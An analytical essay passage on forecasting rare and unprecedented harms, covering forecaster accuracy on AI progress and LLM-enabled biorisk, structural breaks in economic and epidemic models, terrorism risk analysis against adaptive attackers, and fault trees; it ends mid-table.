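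Part of the difficulty is that the two sides mostly agreed about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two people expect the same things by 2024, no result in 2024 can show which of them is right about 2100. The questions that resolve in 2030 may separate the two sides better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%.

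Neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. People who weigh evidence impartially should come closer to agreement as they share it, but Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for any outcome to prove them wrong soon. Several participants gave more practical reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They found written threads a poor way to argue about complicated subjects, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies.

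Commenters also questioned the sample. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously. So the 3% may not represent the views of specialists in general. We also can't take very small estimates at face value. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in …") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. Superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but it's unclear by how much.

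### AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute later studied the biological risk from large language models (LLMs) in more detail. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then made forecasts conditional on AI reaching various levels of ability by early 2026.

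The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

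The forecasts of risk and the forecast of timing depend on each other. If q is the probability that AI reaches the threshold, and r is the risk if it does not, then a consistent forecaster's overall risk is

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

Since r cannot be negative, q can be at most 20%. In other words, a person who gives both 0.3% and 1.5% must think the threshold will probably not be reached in time. Once AI reaches it, the 0.3% is out of date, and the same person should move towards 1.5% unless they have learnt something else that lowers the risk. (The equation holds for one consistent person. Medians taken across a group need not obey it.)

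Forecasters do not seem to have changed their estimates that much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the institute surveyed 77 people after o3 had passed the threshold. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because these were partly different kinds of expert and the question also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some may not have known about the test result, and others may have decided, once a machine had passed, that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. Either way, a conditional forecast is a poor guide to what people will believe when the condition is met.

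The 77 people also forecast the result of an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through molecular biology lab tasks with very little instruction. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025. The main measure was how many novices completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
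|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed and greatly overestimated how much AI would help. Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Virologists may have forgotten how difficult these tasks are for beginners, while superforecasters may have started from how rarely untrained people succeed at anything this demanding. This explanation is a guess, and the ranking is also uncertain because the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

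The experiment was also small. With about 76 people in each group, 6.6% and 5.2% are roughly five and four successes. An analysis of all the tasks estimated that language models raised success by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore refuted the large effect many people had predicted on the core tasks, but it did not rule out a moderate one.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. That range is surprisingly narrow, given that they had just overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five and that one extra success in a group of this size adds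 about 1.3 percentage points.

### Does novelty push errors in one direction?

The same forecasters, or very similar ones, expected AI to fall short of expert virologists on a written test and to help novices in the laboratory, and they were wrong about both. In hindsight, it makes sense that the errors went in opposite directions, because the troubleshooting test measured what the model knew, while the laboratory trial measured what beginners could physically do with that knowledge. But before the results were in, nobody could have told the direction of either error from the newness of the technology.

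A broader survey shows the same mixture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most were fairly junior, and many expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by about 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
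| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics, slightly too high on software repairs, and much too low on security and revenue. Many had assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold, so the trend rule would have failed too. Their errors about effects on the world went in both directions, since they underestimated revenue by half but expected three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. The results therefore do not support the conclusion that people underestimate test scores and overestimate effects on the world.

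The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems, or 33%, so the 2026 question can't resolve lower than that. A score based on 15 problems is noisy, but it matches what the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

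In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians allowed for less than half an hour of further progress in the remaining seven months.

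Superforecasters did adjust after surprising results, which is easier than predicting them. In the 2022 tournament they were more sceptical about AI than the experts, but by spring 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's overall importance by about twice as much as the experts had.

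Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of AI forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the outcomes most, experts underestimated them somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic. Todd had argued for rapid progress himself, and his own forecasts were also too low. His evidence is a good reason to raise forecasts of AI capability similar to those he scored, but a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of what criminals will do with that capability, because forecasts for the novice trial were too high.

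When conditions are changing, a forecaster has more reason to widen the range of possible rates than to move its centre. For rare events, widening the range can raise the probability even if the centre stays the same. Suppose the annual chance of a theft was 1% under the old conditions, and the change is equally likely to have multiplied or divided it by ten. The probability for next year is then the average of 10% and 0.1%, or about 5%. This result depends on how much the rate might have changed, which the forecaster cannot estimate from the historical count.

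### Economics: when a correct model goes out of date

These AI forecasts mostly came from judgement, so they can't show how well an explicit causal model would have done. Economists, epidemiologists and ecologists have built such models for decades and compared their predictions with outcomes. A model can predict a structural break or help forecasters recover after one, and its record on these two tasks can be very different.

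In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why models based on past behaviour might fail when a government changes policy. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that people base their behaviour partly on the policy they expect, so an economist who estimates a relationship under one policy cannot assume that it will hold under another.

The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of inflation above that:

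unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people have long expected inflation of 2%, the historical data will fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that treats this line as fixed would expect inflation of 6% to bring unemployment down to 3%. That might work for a short time, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the line becomes unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation. The economist's equation failed because it left out expectations, not because the slope or the underlying mechanism changed.

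Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps made this argument in the late 1960s, before inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. They predicted a structural break by reasoning about its causes, and could not have done so by counting earlier years. But they predicted only what would happen if governments kept trying to use the trade-off, and could not give the date or size of the change. Lucas thought the big statistical models of the time were good at short-term forecasting, but he objected to using them to compare policies.

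He wanted economists to model people's preferences and expectations directly, because he hoped these would stay stable when policy changed. But a model can include the right kind of cause and still describe it badly. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested several such models of American monetary policy around 2000 and found that some were less stable than the simpler models they were meant to replace.

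In the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail. They found that after a structural break, a simple rule that ignores causes can forecast better than a model that had the causes exactly right before the break. They also found that the most damaging breaks are shifts in the long-run average of a series, because a model's forecasts keep returning towards the old average.

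The payment firm's card frauds show how this works. Suppose the long-run average is 100 frauds a month, and after any disturbance the count moves halfway back to the average each month. The firm's analyst knows both facts. In March the fraudsters adopt a better tool, which raises the long-run average to 260, but nobody tells the analyst. Leaving out random variation, the next four months look like this:

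| Month | Actual frauds | Analyst's model | No-change rule | Model plus last month's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 180 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| April | 220 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
| May | 240 | 160 | 220 | 240 |
| June | 250 | 170 | 240 | 250 |

In March every method's forecast is 80 frauds too low, because none of them can predict the new tool. After that, the analyst's model stays 80 too low, while the no-change rule is 40 too low in April, 20 in May and 10 in June. The rule doesn't model what causes fraud, but its error shrinks because last month's count already includes the effect of the tool.

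The last column shows the repair that Clements and Hendry describe, in which the analyst keeps the model but adds its error from the previous month to each new forecast. In this example the forecasts are right from April onwards, because the model's rate of change is still correct and the correction adds the missing 80. So a causal model can do at least as well as a simple rule after a break, if the analyst uses recent errors to correct its forecasts.

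The correction makes forecasts less accurate when no break has occurred, because last month's error was then only chance. In that case, the variance of the forecast errors is twice as high with the corrected model as with the analyst's uncorrected model, and a third higher with the no-change rule. A forecaster should therefore correct the model only if they expect many breaks.

Sometimes an economist can instead correct the causal part of the model. In the 1980s, after a change in the law, British banks began paying interest on current accounts. People then held far more money in those accounts than existing models predicted, because the models assumed the accounts paid no interest. Hendry and Neil Ericsson replaced the market interest rate in their equation with the gap between that rate and the rate the accounts now paid, and much the same equation fitted the new period. This works better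 than adjusting the next forecast by the last error, but the economist has to know what changed.

All of these repairs need new outcomes. The payment firm sees new card frauds every day and can correct its forecasts within weeks. It has no outcomes for a large theft by a new kind of attacker, so the no-change rule will keep forecasting zero and there is no last error to add.

### Epidemics: missing the turning points

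Epidemiologists often understand how a disease spreads. In the simplest model, each infected person infects R others, and cases grow while R is above one. If R starts at 2.5 and falls only because people become immune, cases peak when 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of the population has had the disease. The first wave of COVID-19 in New York City peaked in spring 2020, and a survey soon afterwards found antibodies in only about a fifth of residents. People had stayed at home, partly on government orders and partly out of fear. The model of transmission was sound, but using it to forecast cases also required forecasting how people would behave, which was much harder.

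The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested many such models on the same questions. Each week, research groups sent it forecasts of cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, with uncertainty ranges. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that about two thirds of the models forecast deaths more accurately than a no-change rule. Combining the models gave the most consistently accurate forecasts, much as taking the median had helped in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

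Cases were harder to forecast. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US*, Lopez and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models beat a baseline that assumed no change overall, but they did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. While cases were climbing in the winter wave of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the teams' 95% ranges contained the true number less than half the time.

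Forecasts of deaths were probably better because most people who die of COVID-19 test positive some weeks earlier. When cases start rising or falling, a modeller can forecast that deaths will follow. No equally useful signal comes before a turn in cases. A causal model's success in predicting a turning point may therefore depend more on whether modellers can observe an earlier step in the process than on how well the model describes the disease.

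For longer forecasts, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams to project months ahead under stated assumptions, such as how many people would accept a vaccine. Because these were conditional forecasts made with causal models, we can check the assumptions separately from the reasoning. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton et al., 2023) found that the assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a new variant invalidated them. While the assumptions held, the combined projections were fairly well calibrated. The teams were much better at working out what followed from a situation than at predicting how long it would last.

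### Ecology: taking a model somewhere new

Ecologists can test whether a model still works in another place or period. Many of their models are correlative, which means they record the climates where a species lives and predict that it will live wherever the climate is similar. *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time but Low Predictive Accuracy for Range Change* (Rapacciuolo et al., 2012) tests nine kinds of correlative model by fitting them to old records of British plants, birds and butterflies, then using them to predict where the same species would be some decades later.

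The models were poor at identifying the places that a species had newly occupied or abandoned, which is what a conservation planner most wants to know. They did well by the usual measures of accuracy, but most species still lived in most of the same places, so a model could score well by predicting little change. An average score can hide a failure to predict these changes, just as it can hide a failure to predict rare thefts.

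Causal models have predicted better than correlative ones in at least one large test. *Predictive ability of a process-based versus a correlative species distribution model* (Higgins et al., 2020) compared the two on 664 Australian eucalypt and acacia species. The process-based model represented how plants take up and use resources as they grow. The researchers fitted both models to Australian data, then predicted where the trees would grow on other continents that people had taken them to. The process-based model made the better predictions for those continents, although the correlative model had fitted the Australian data better.

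The comparison is between one model of each kind, and trees are easier to study than economies, but the result suggests that causal knowledge is most useful when the surroundings change and the underlying mechanism stays the same. A eucalypt grows in much the same way in California as in Australia, so a model of its physiology still applies. In the economic and epidemic cases, people changed their behaviour or the virus itself changed, and parts of the model that had been correct became wrong.

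The payment firm could make the same distinction in its own list of causal routes. A transfer will move between the firm's accounts in the same way whoever starts it, so an engineer's estimate of how much money could leave before an alarm sounds may remain accurate for a new kind of attacker. But estimates of how many people will try, and which weakness they will choose, depend on decisions the attackers haven't made yet.

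## Why are attacks by adaptive opponents harder to forecast than accidents?

Attacks differ from accidents because attackers make decisions. A thief can look for a weak building, whereas weak buildings don't make a city more likely to have an earthquake. An adaptive adversary is an opponent who learns about the defences and chooses an attack accordingly. The Lucas critique is also about people who react, but an attacker may be trying to beat the forecast, while consumers aren't trying to beat the economist's.

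### Estimates that change the attack

Analysts often estimate the risk of an attack with a formula that resembles the ones engineers use for equipment failures:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given an attack) × loss from a successful attack.

If the payment firm's managers estimate a 10% chance of an attempted attack next year, a 5% chance that it succeeds, and a loss of 100 million if it does, the expected loss for the year is 500,000. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this kind of calculation works for pumps and earthquakes but not for people, because people can react to the estimate.

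Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might skip the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and choose the one in the middle. The ranking is then self-defeating, since the attacks at the top now have a probability of zero. Another attacker, with no idea which attack would work, might trust the experts and choose the one ranked as most likely. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and it would have been just as accurate if the experts had ordered the attacks at random.

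Real attackers probably don't follow either rule exactly. But the same ranking can be perfectly right or completely wrong depending on how the attacker uses it, which the experts may not know. Keeping the ranking secret helps only a little, because attackers can often see the defences or guess that the defender has protected whatever it values most.

The formula also leaves out timing. Suppose a fault in the payment firm's monitoring gives a thief an 80% chance of success on one day in a hundred, and the chance is 5% on all other days. The average is just under 6%, which is right for a thief who strikes at random. A thief who can see the fault and waits for it will succeed 80% of the time. Brown and Cox conclude that "the probability of success given an attack" has no definite value until the analyst says how patient the attacker is.

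### The same probabilities, a different best defence

Even perfect secrecy does not help if attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out plan A or plan B but not both, and wants only to succeed. Both sides agree that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would save 900,000 of those lives if that target were hit, or both lightly, which would save 800,000 whichever were hit.

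If the attacker can learn nothing more, they will choose B. The defender should then protect B heavily, because that saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000, expected lives, while splitting the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000, or 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Protecting B alone still saves 540,000 expected lives. Splitting the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000, or 480,000, from attacks using B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 96,000, from attacks using A. The total is 576,000, so the defender should now split the defences.

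The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were the same in both cases. Even if they were perfectly calibrated, the defender also needed to know whether the attacker could test plan B.

The attacker's research matters to the defender only if it could change the attacker's choice. If it could only move the chance for B up to 80% or down to 40%, and the chance for A to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B whatever the result. The defender can ignore such research, which makes the problem a little easier.

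A defender who does not know what research is possible can't give a single probability for each attack. Depending on the research, the probabilities of A and B are:

- 0 and 1 if the attacker can test neither plan;
- 0.4 and 0.6 if the attacker can test only B;
- 0.3 and 0.42 if the attacker can test both and uses A whenever it will work.

A collection like this, containing every set of probabilities that fits what the defender knows, is called an uncertainty set. The robust choice is the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The table gives the expected deaths for each defence.

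| Defence | Attacker can test neither | Can test B | Can test both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting both targets lightly is the robust choice. It adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be unable to test anything, which the defender accepts in order to guard against an attacker who can. The choice also depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. If the analyst includes every far-fetched one, the most far-fetched will end up determining the defense.

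Brown and Cox suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat. In their example, an attacker who can test two plans in advance has a 28% chance of finding that neither will work, and then does not attack. This makes an attack less likely, but it raises the chance of a successful one from 60% to 72%, because the attacker no longer wastes the attempt on a plan that will fail. These figures do not support their claim that this case carries the lowest risk to the defender.

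### Counts that depend on who attacked

A long record of attacks could still mislead forecasters, even though it shows what attackers did with whatever they knew. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record of over 2,000 attacks by two methods, here called X and Y.

| Attackers | Successes with method X | Successes with method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
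| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender can see only the bottom row of the table, where X succeeds four times as often as Y, and so spends the budget on stopping X. But Y is about twice as likely as X to succeed for both skilled and ordinary attackers. X looks more dangerous only because nearly all the skilled attackers used it. If the new defences lead everyone who used X to switch to Y, and the success rates in the table still hold, about 920 of those 1,100 attacks will succeed instead of 505.

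Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It also occurs in medicine, where a good treatment can look bad because doctors give it to the sickest patients. The defender needs separate base rates for skilled and ordinary attackers, which a larger sample would not provide because only the attackers know who was skilled. The 91% figure comes from just eleven attacks, which skilled attackers may have chosen because they were unusually easy, so the true effect of switching could be smaller. Whether or not it is smaller, the defender can't estimate it from the bottom row.

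### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

Brown had already sat on a committee that reviewed a real assessment of this kind, the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, which covered both technical matters and choices, such as which target terrorists would select.

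The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and the way the assessment represented terrorists. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the review committee, summarised the case. It objected that experts had estimated the probabilities of terrorists' decisions as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake. The committee wanted analysts to model terrorists' goals and use them to work out the probability of each attack.

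Any one detailed attack is unlikely, but an event tree adds up the probabilities of all its branches, and a thousand attacks with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each come to about 1%. This weakens an argument by Parnell and colleagues, who imagine using the same method before September 2001. They argue that experts would have given a small probability to the target and another to the weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant.

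A much stronger objection is that terrorists don't choose targets at random. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 1 million at any of nine targets and 100 million at a tenth. An attacker who picks at random causes an average loss of 10.9 million. One who knows about the tenth target and chooses it causes a loss of 100 million.

DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts who gave the probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and taken them into account. It also said that only one of the supposed mathematical errors was real, and that it had not affected the results. Its strongest argument was against the committee's alternative, which assumes that terrorists always choose the most harmful attack. DHS pointed out that the US government had spent a decade modelling the consequences of such attacks and still could not always predict them, so terrorists were unlikely to do better.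 A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, which may be quite different from the true ones.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, then defended event trees in general. They treated a probability as a degree of belief, given what the analyst knows, so an analyst can estimate the chance of an attack under the present defences and estimate it again when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the chance of a natural disaster, though they accepted that the conditions may be harder to spell out. They also recommended showing officials the old estimate next to the new one, because nobody can be sure that terrorists have noticed a new defence.

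Refusing to give numbers can also mislead readers, as Ezell and colleagues show with an American intelligence report from 1951. The report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had a 65% chance in mind, but State Department readers took the phrase to mean a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

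Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 paper to answer this defence. Ezell objected in a letter, and they replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell had said that analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. He had also complained that their examples were toys, and they answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, although a counterexample can't show how often real assessments go wrong.

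Their evidence about experts has held up less well. They cited Tetlock's earlier research to argue that expert forecasts of political events are slightly worse than random guesses. Superforecasters in the intelligence tournaments, which began the same year, did far better than that, though few of the questions were about novel attacks.

Brown and Cox had a stronger argument about a crisis-warning system that Ezell had praised for its targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. They quoted an evaluation which found that a crude model could nearly meet these targets by relying on whether a country was already in conflict. Such a model is close to the no-change rule and misses every new war.

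Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since Bennett managed the assessment programme at the department and Brown had helped write the criticism. They disagreed less than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can hold a coherent probability about an attacker's choice. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers may learn, and their main complaint is that experts who simply state a probability usually skip this step. The A and B example supports that complaint, because a defender who never asked whether the attacker could test plan B would have no reason to consider splitting the defences.

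### Modelling the attacker's choice

Attacker–defender models put the committee's advice into practice. For each possible defence, the analyst works out which attack would be best for the attacker and how much damage it would do. The defender then chooses the defence for which that damage is smallest.

Suppose now that the attacker choosing between plans A and B can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible, but can't test either plan. If the defender protects B heavily, plan B would kill 60,000 people on average and plan A 300,000, so the attacker chooses A. If the defender protects A heavily, plan B would kill 600,000. If the defender splits the defences, the attacker's best option is B, which would kill 120,000. Splitting is therefore best, even though this attacker has done no research. When the attacker cared only about success, protecting B was better. The best defence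 depends on what the attacker wants and can see, as well as on what they know.

Some versions add another stage, in which the defender responds to the attack with whatever resources are left. In game-theoretic models, each side also reasons about the other. Analysts look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. To find one, they usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. This is hard to believe about terrorists and governments, since both try to conceal their aims and beliefs.

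David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009 to avoid this assumption. (Banks was also on the bioterrorism committee.) The method advises only one side, usually the defender, and treats what the attacker wants and believes as uncertain. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply it to terrorism. In outline, the defender:

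1. lists the attacker's options, and gives a range of possibilities for what the attacker wants and how likely the attacker thinks each option is to succeed;
2. draws one set of aims and beliefs at random from those ranges and works out which option would be best for an attacker who held them;
3. repeats this thousands of times, and uses the share of simulated attackers who choose an option as its probability.

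In one invented example, the US government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the government chose. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces a type of attacker who will think through its decision, and a 20% chance that it faces a second type, whose reasoning it knows less about. In 10,000 simulations of each type, the first attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39% of the time. The overall probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 39%, or 75%.

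With a 75% probability of an attempt, using marshals scores 74 on the government's scale of outcomes, and not using them scores 46. Marshals remain the better choice as long as the probability is above about 31%, which it is even for the second type of attacker, so the government could have got the probability badly wrong and still made the right decision. Because every input is invented, the example demonstrates the procedure but doesn't test its accuracy.

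The same approach offers an alternative to the robust choice between plans A and B. Suppose the defender thinks there is a probability q that the attacker can test B, and that otherwise the attacker can test neither plan. Protecting B heavily leads to 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths, and splitting the defences leads to 120,000 + 24,000q. Splitting is better if q is above 62.5%. A defender who thinks q is about 20% would therefore protect B heavily, but one who can't give a figure for q might prefer the robust choice.

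To model an attacker's choice, the defender needs to know, at least roughly, what the attacker wants, which attacks the attacker has thought of, and how likely the attacker thinks each is to work. In cases like the hijacking example, the defender also needs to know what the attacker expects the defender to do. That depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and the chain could go on forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information and use a deliberately uninformative distribution for what remains unknown. They then check whether changing that distribution would change the decision, and treat the analysis as unfinished if it would.

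Known groups reveal some of this information through their statements, past attacks and finances. The payment firm's managers know almost nothing about a new kind of attacker, so their ranges would have to be very wide. The simulation would still produce a probability, but it would depend mostly on how the managers chose to represent what they didn't know.

### Where base rates survive

All these arguments are about which attack comes next, and they don't establish whether the total number of attacks changes. If attackers move from a guarded target to an unguarded one, the total may stay the same.

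In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) used the worldwide record since 1968 to estimate how likely it was that at least one attack would be as deadly as those of September 2001. Those attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest event in the data, so they couldn't estimate the probability by counting similar cases. Instead, they fitted curves to the death tolls of the larger attacks and extended the curves to higher death tolls.

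As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 attacks have each killed at least 10 people, and attacks become 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. We would then expect 40 attacks with at least 100 deaths, 1.6 with at least 1,000, and about 0.4 with at least 2,700. The chance of at least one attack that kills 2,700 or more is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third. Clauset and Woodard's estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve used.

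An attack of that size was therefore unlikely but not extraordinary, even though its method surprised nearly everyone. The result was similar using only data up to 1998, before the attacks, so a forecaster that year could have used the curve to warn of a very deadly attack somewhere in the world. Although terrorists had changed their targets and methods many times over those thirty years, the distribution of death tolls was still informative.

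The number of attacks was harder to predict than the distribution of their sizes. To forecast the following decade, Clauset and Woodard had to use several scenarios for the number of attacks each year, and the probability of a very large attack depended heavily on the scenario. Their method also treats the size of each attack as independent of the others. It assumes that the curve continues beyond the data, which might not hold if a new weapon let a small group kill far more people than before. Nobody in 1998 could have used the curve to work out that aircraft needed protection.

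The total number of attacks can stay steady when the supply of attackers limits it and there are plenty of other targets. Take the 50 firms that between them had four large thefts in 20 years, a rate of 0.4% per firm each year. Suppose ten of them install a new safeguard and the thieves move to the other 40. The total is still one theft every five years, but the rate is now zero at the protected firms and 0.5% at the rest. An insurer that covers all 50 can keep using the old base rate, but that rate is now wrong for every individual firm.

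Comparing the two groups would also mislead the managers about the safeguard. It has not prevented any thefts so far, but because the protected firms have had none, the managers could conclude that installing it everywhere would stop theft. If all fifty firms installed it, some thieves might give up and others might find a way round it, and the comparison can't show how many would do each.

Base rates for attacks are therefore most reliable for totals over many targets and several years, and for the general distribution of losses. They are much less reliable for a single target, and least reliable for a particular method at a particular target, because attackers can change their target and method most easily. For the payment firm, the pooled rate of 0.4% is a starting point only for theft by familiar kinds of thief, because the new tools may have increased both the number of people able to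 attempt a large theft and the amount each can take.

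## How are causal routes to an unprecedented harm listed and given probabilities?

The payment firm has no useful count of thefts by the new kind of attacker, so its managers could instead list the ways such a theft might happen. American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. No accident at a commercial reactor had killed members of the public, but the industry was too young for that record to be strong evidence of safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

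The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting, a disaster that had never happened. It did this by combining the probabilities of smaller failures that engineers knew a good deal about, such as pumps failing to start and valves sticking. The resulting estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group appointed by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures.

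In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick reduced the method to asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The analyst answers these questions for every route to the harm, and the risk is the whole list of answers. Kaplan and Garrick objected to keeping only the product of probability and loss. A 1% chance of losing 100 million and a certain loss of 1 million have the same product, but the first could bankrupt a firm that would survive the second. They also wanted the list to include the residual, as a final entry for everything nobody had thought of.

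### Backwards from the harm

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and lists what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, stopping at events whose probability someone can estimate. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the effect, and with an AND gate if all of them have to occur.

The managers put "an attacker of the new kind steals a large sum next year" at the top of the tree and join two routes to it with an OR gate. In one, the attacker steals an employee's credentials and then gets a payment past the approval check. In the other, the attacker deceives someone who approves payments, and nobody stops the transfer in time. An AND gate joins the two steps in each route. The probabilities are invented.

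| Route | First step | Second step, given the first | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
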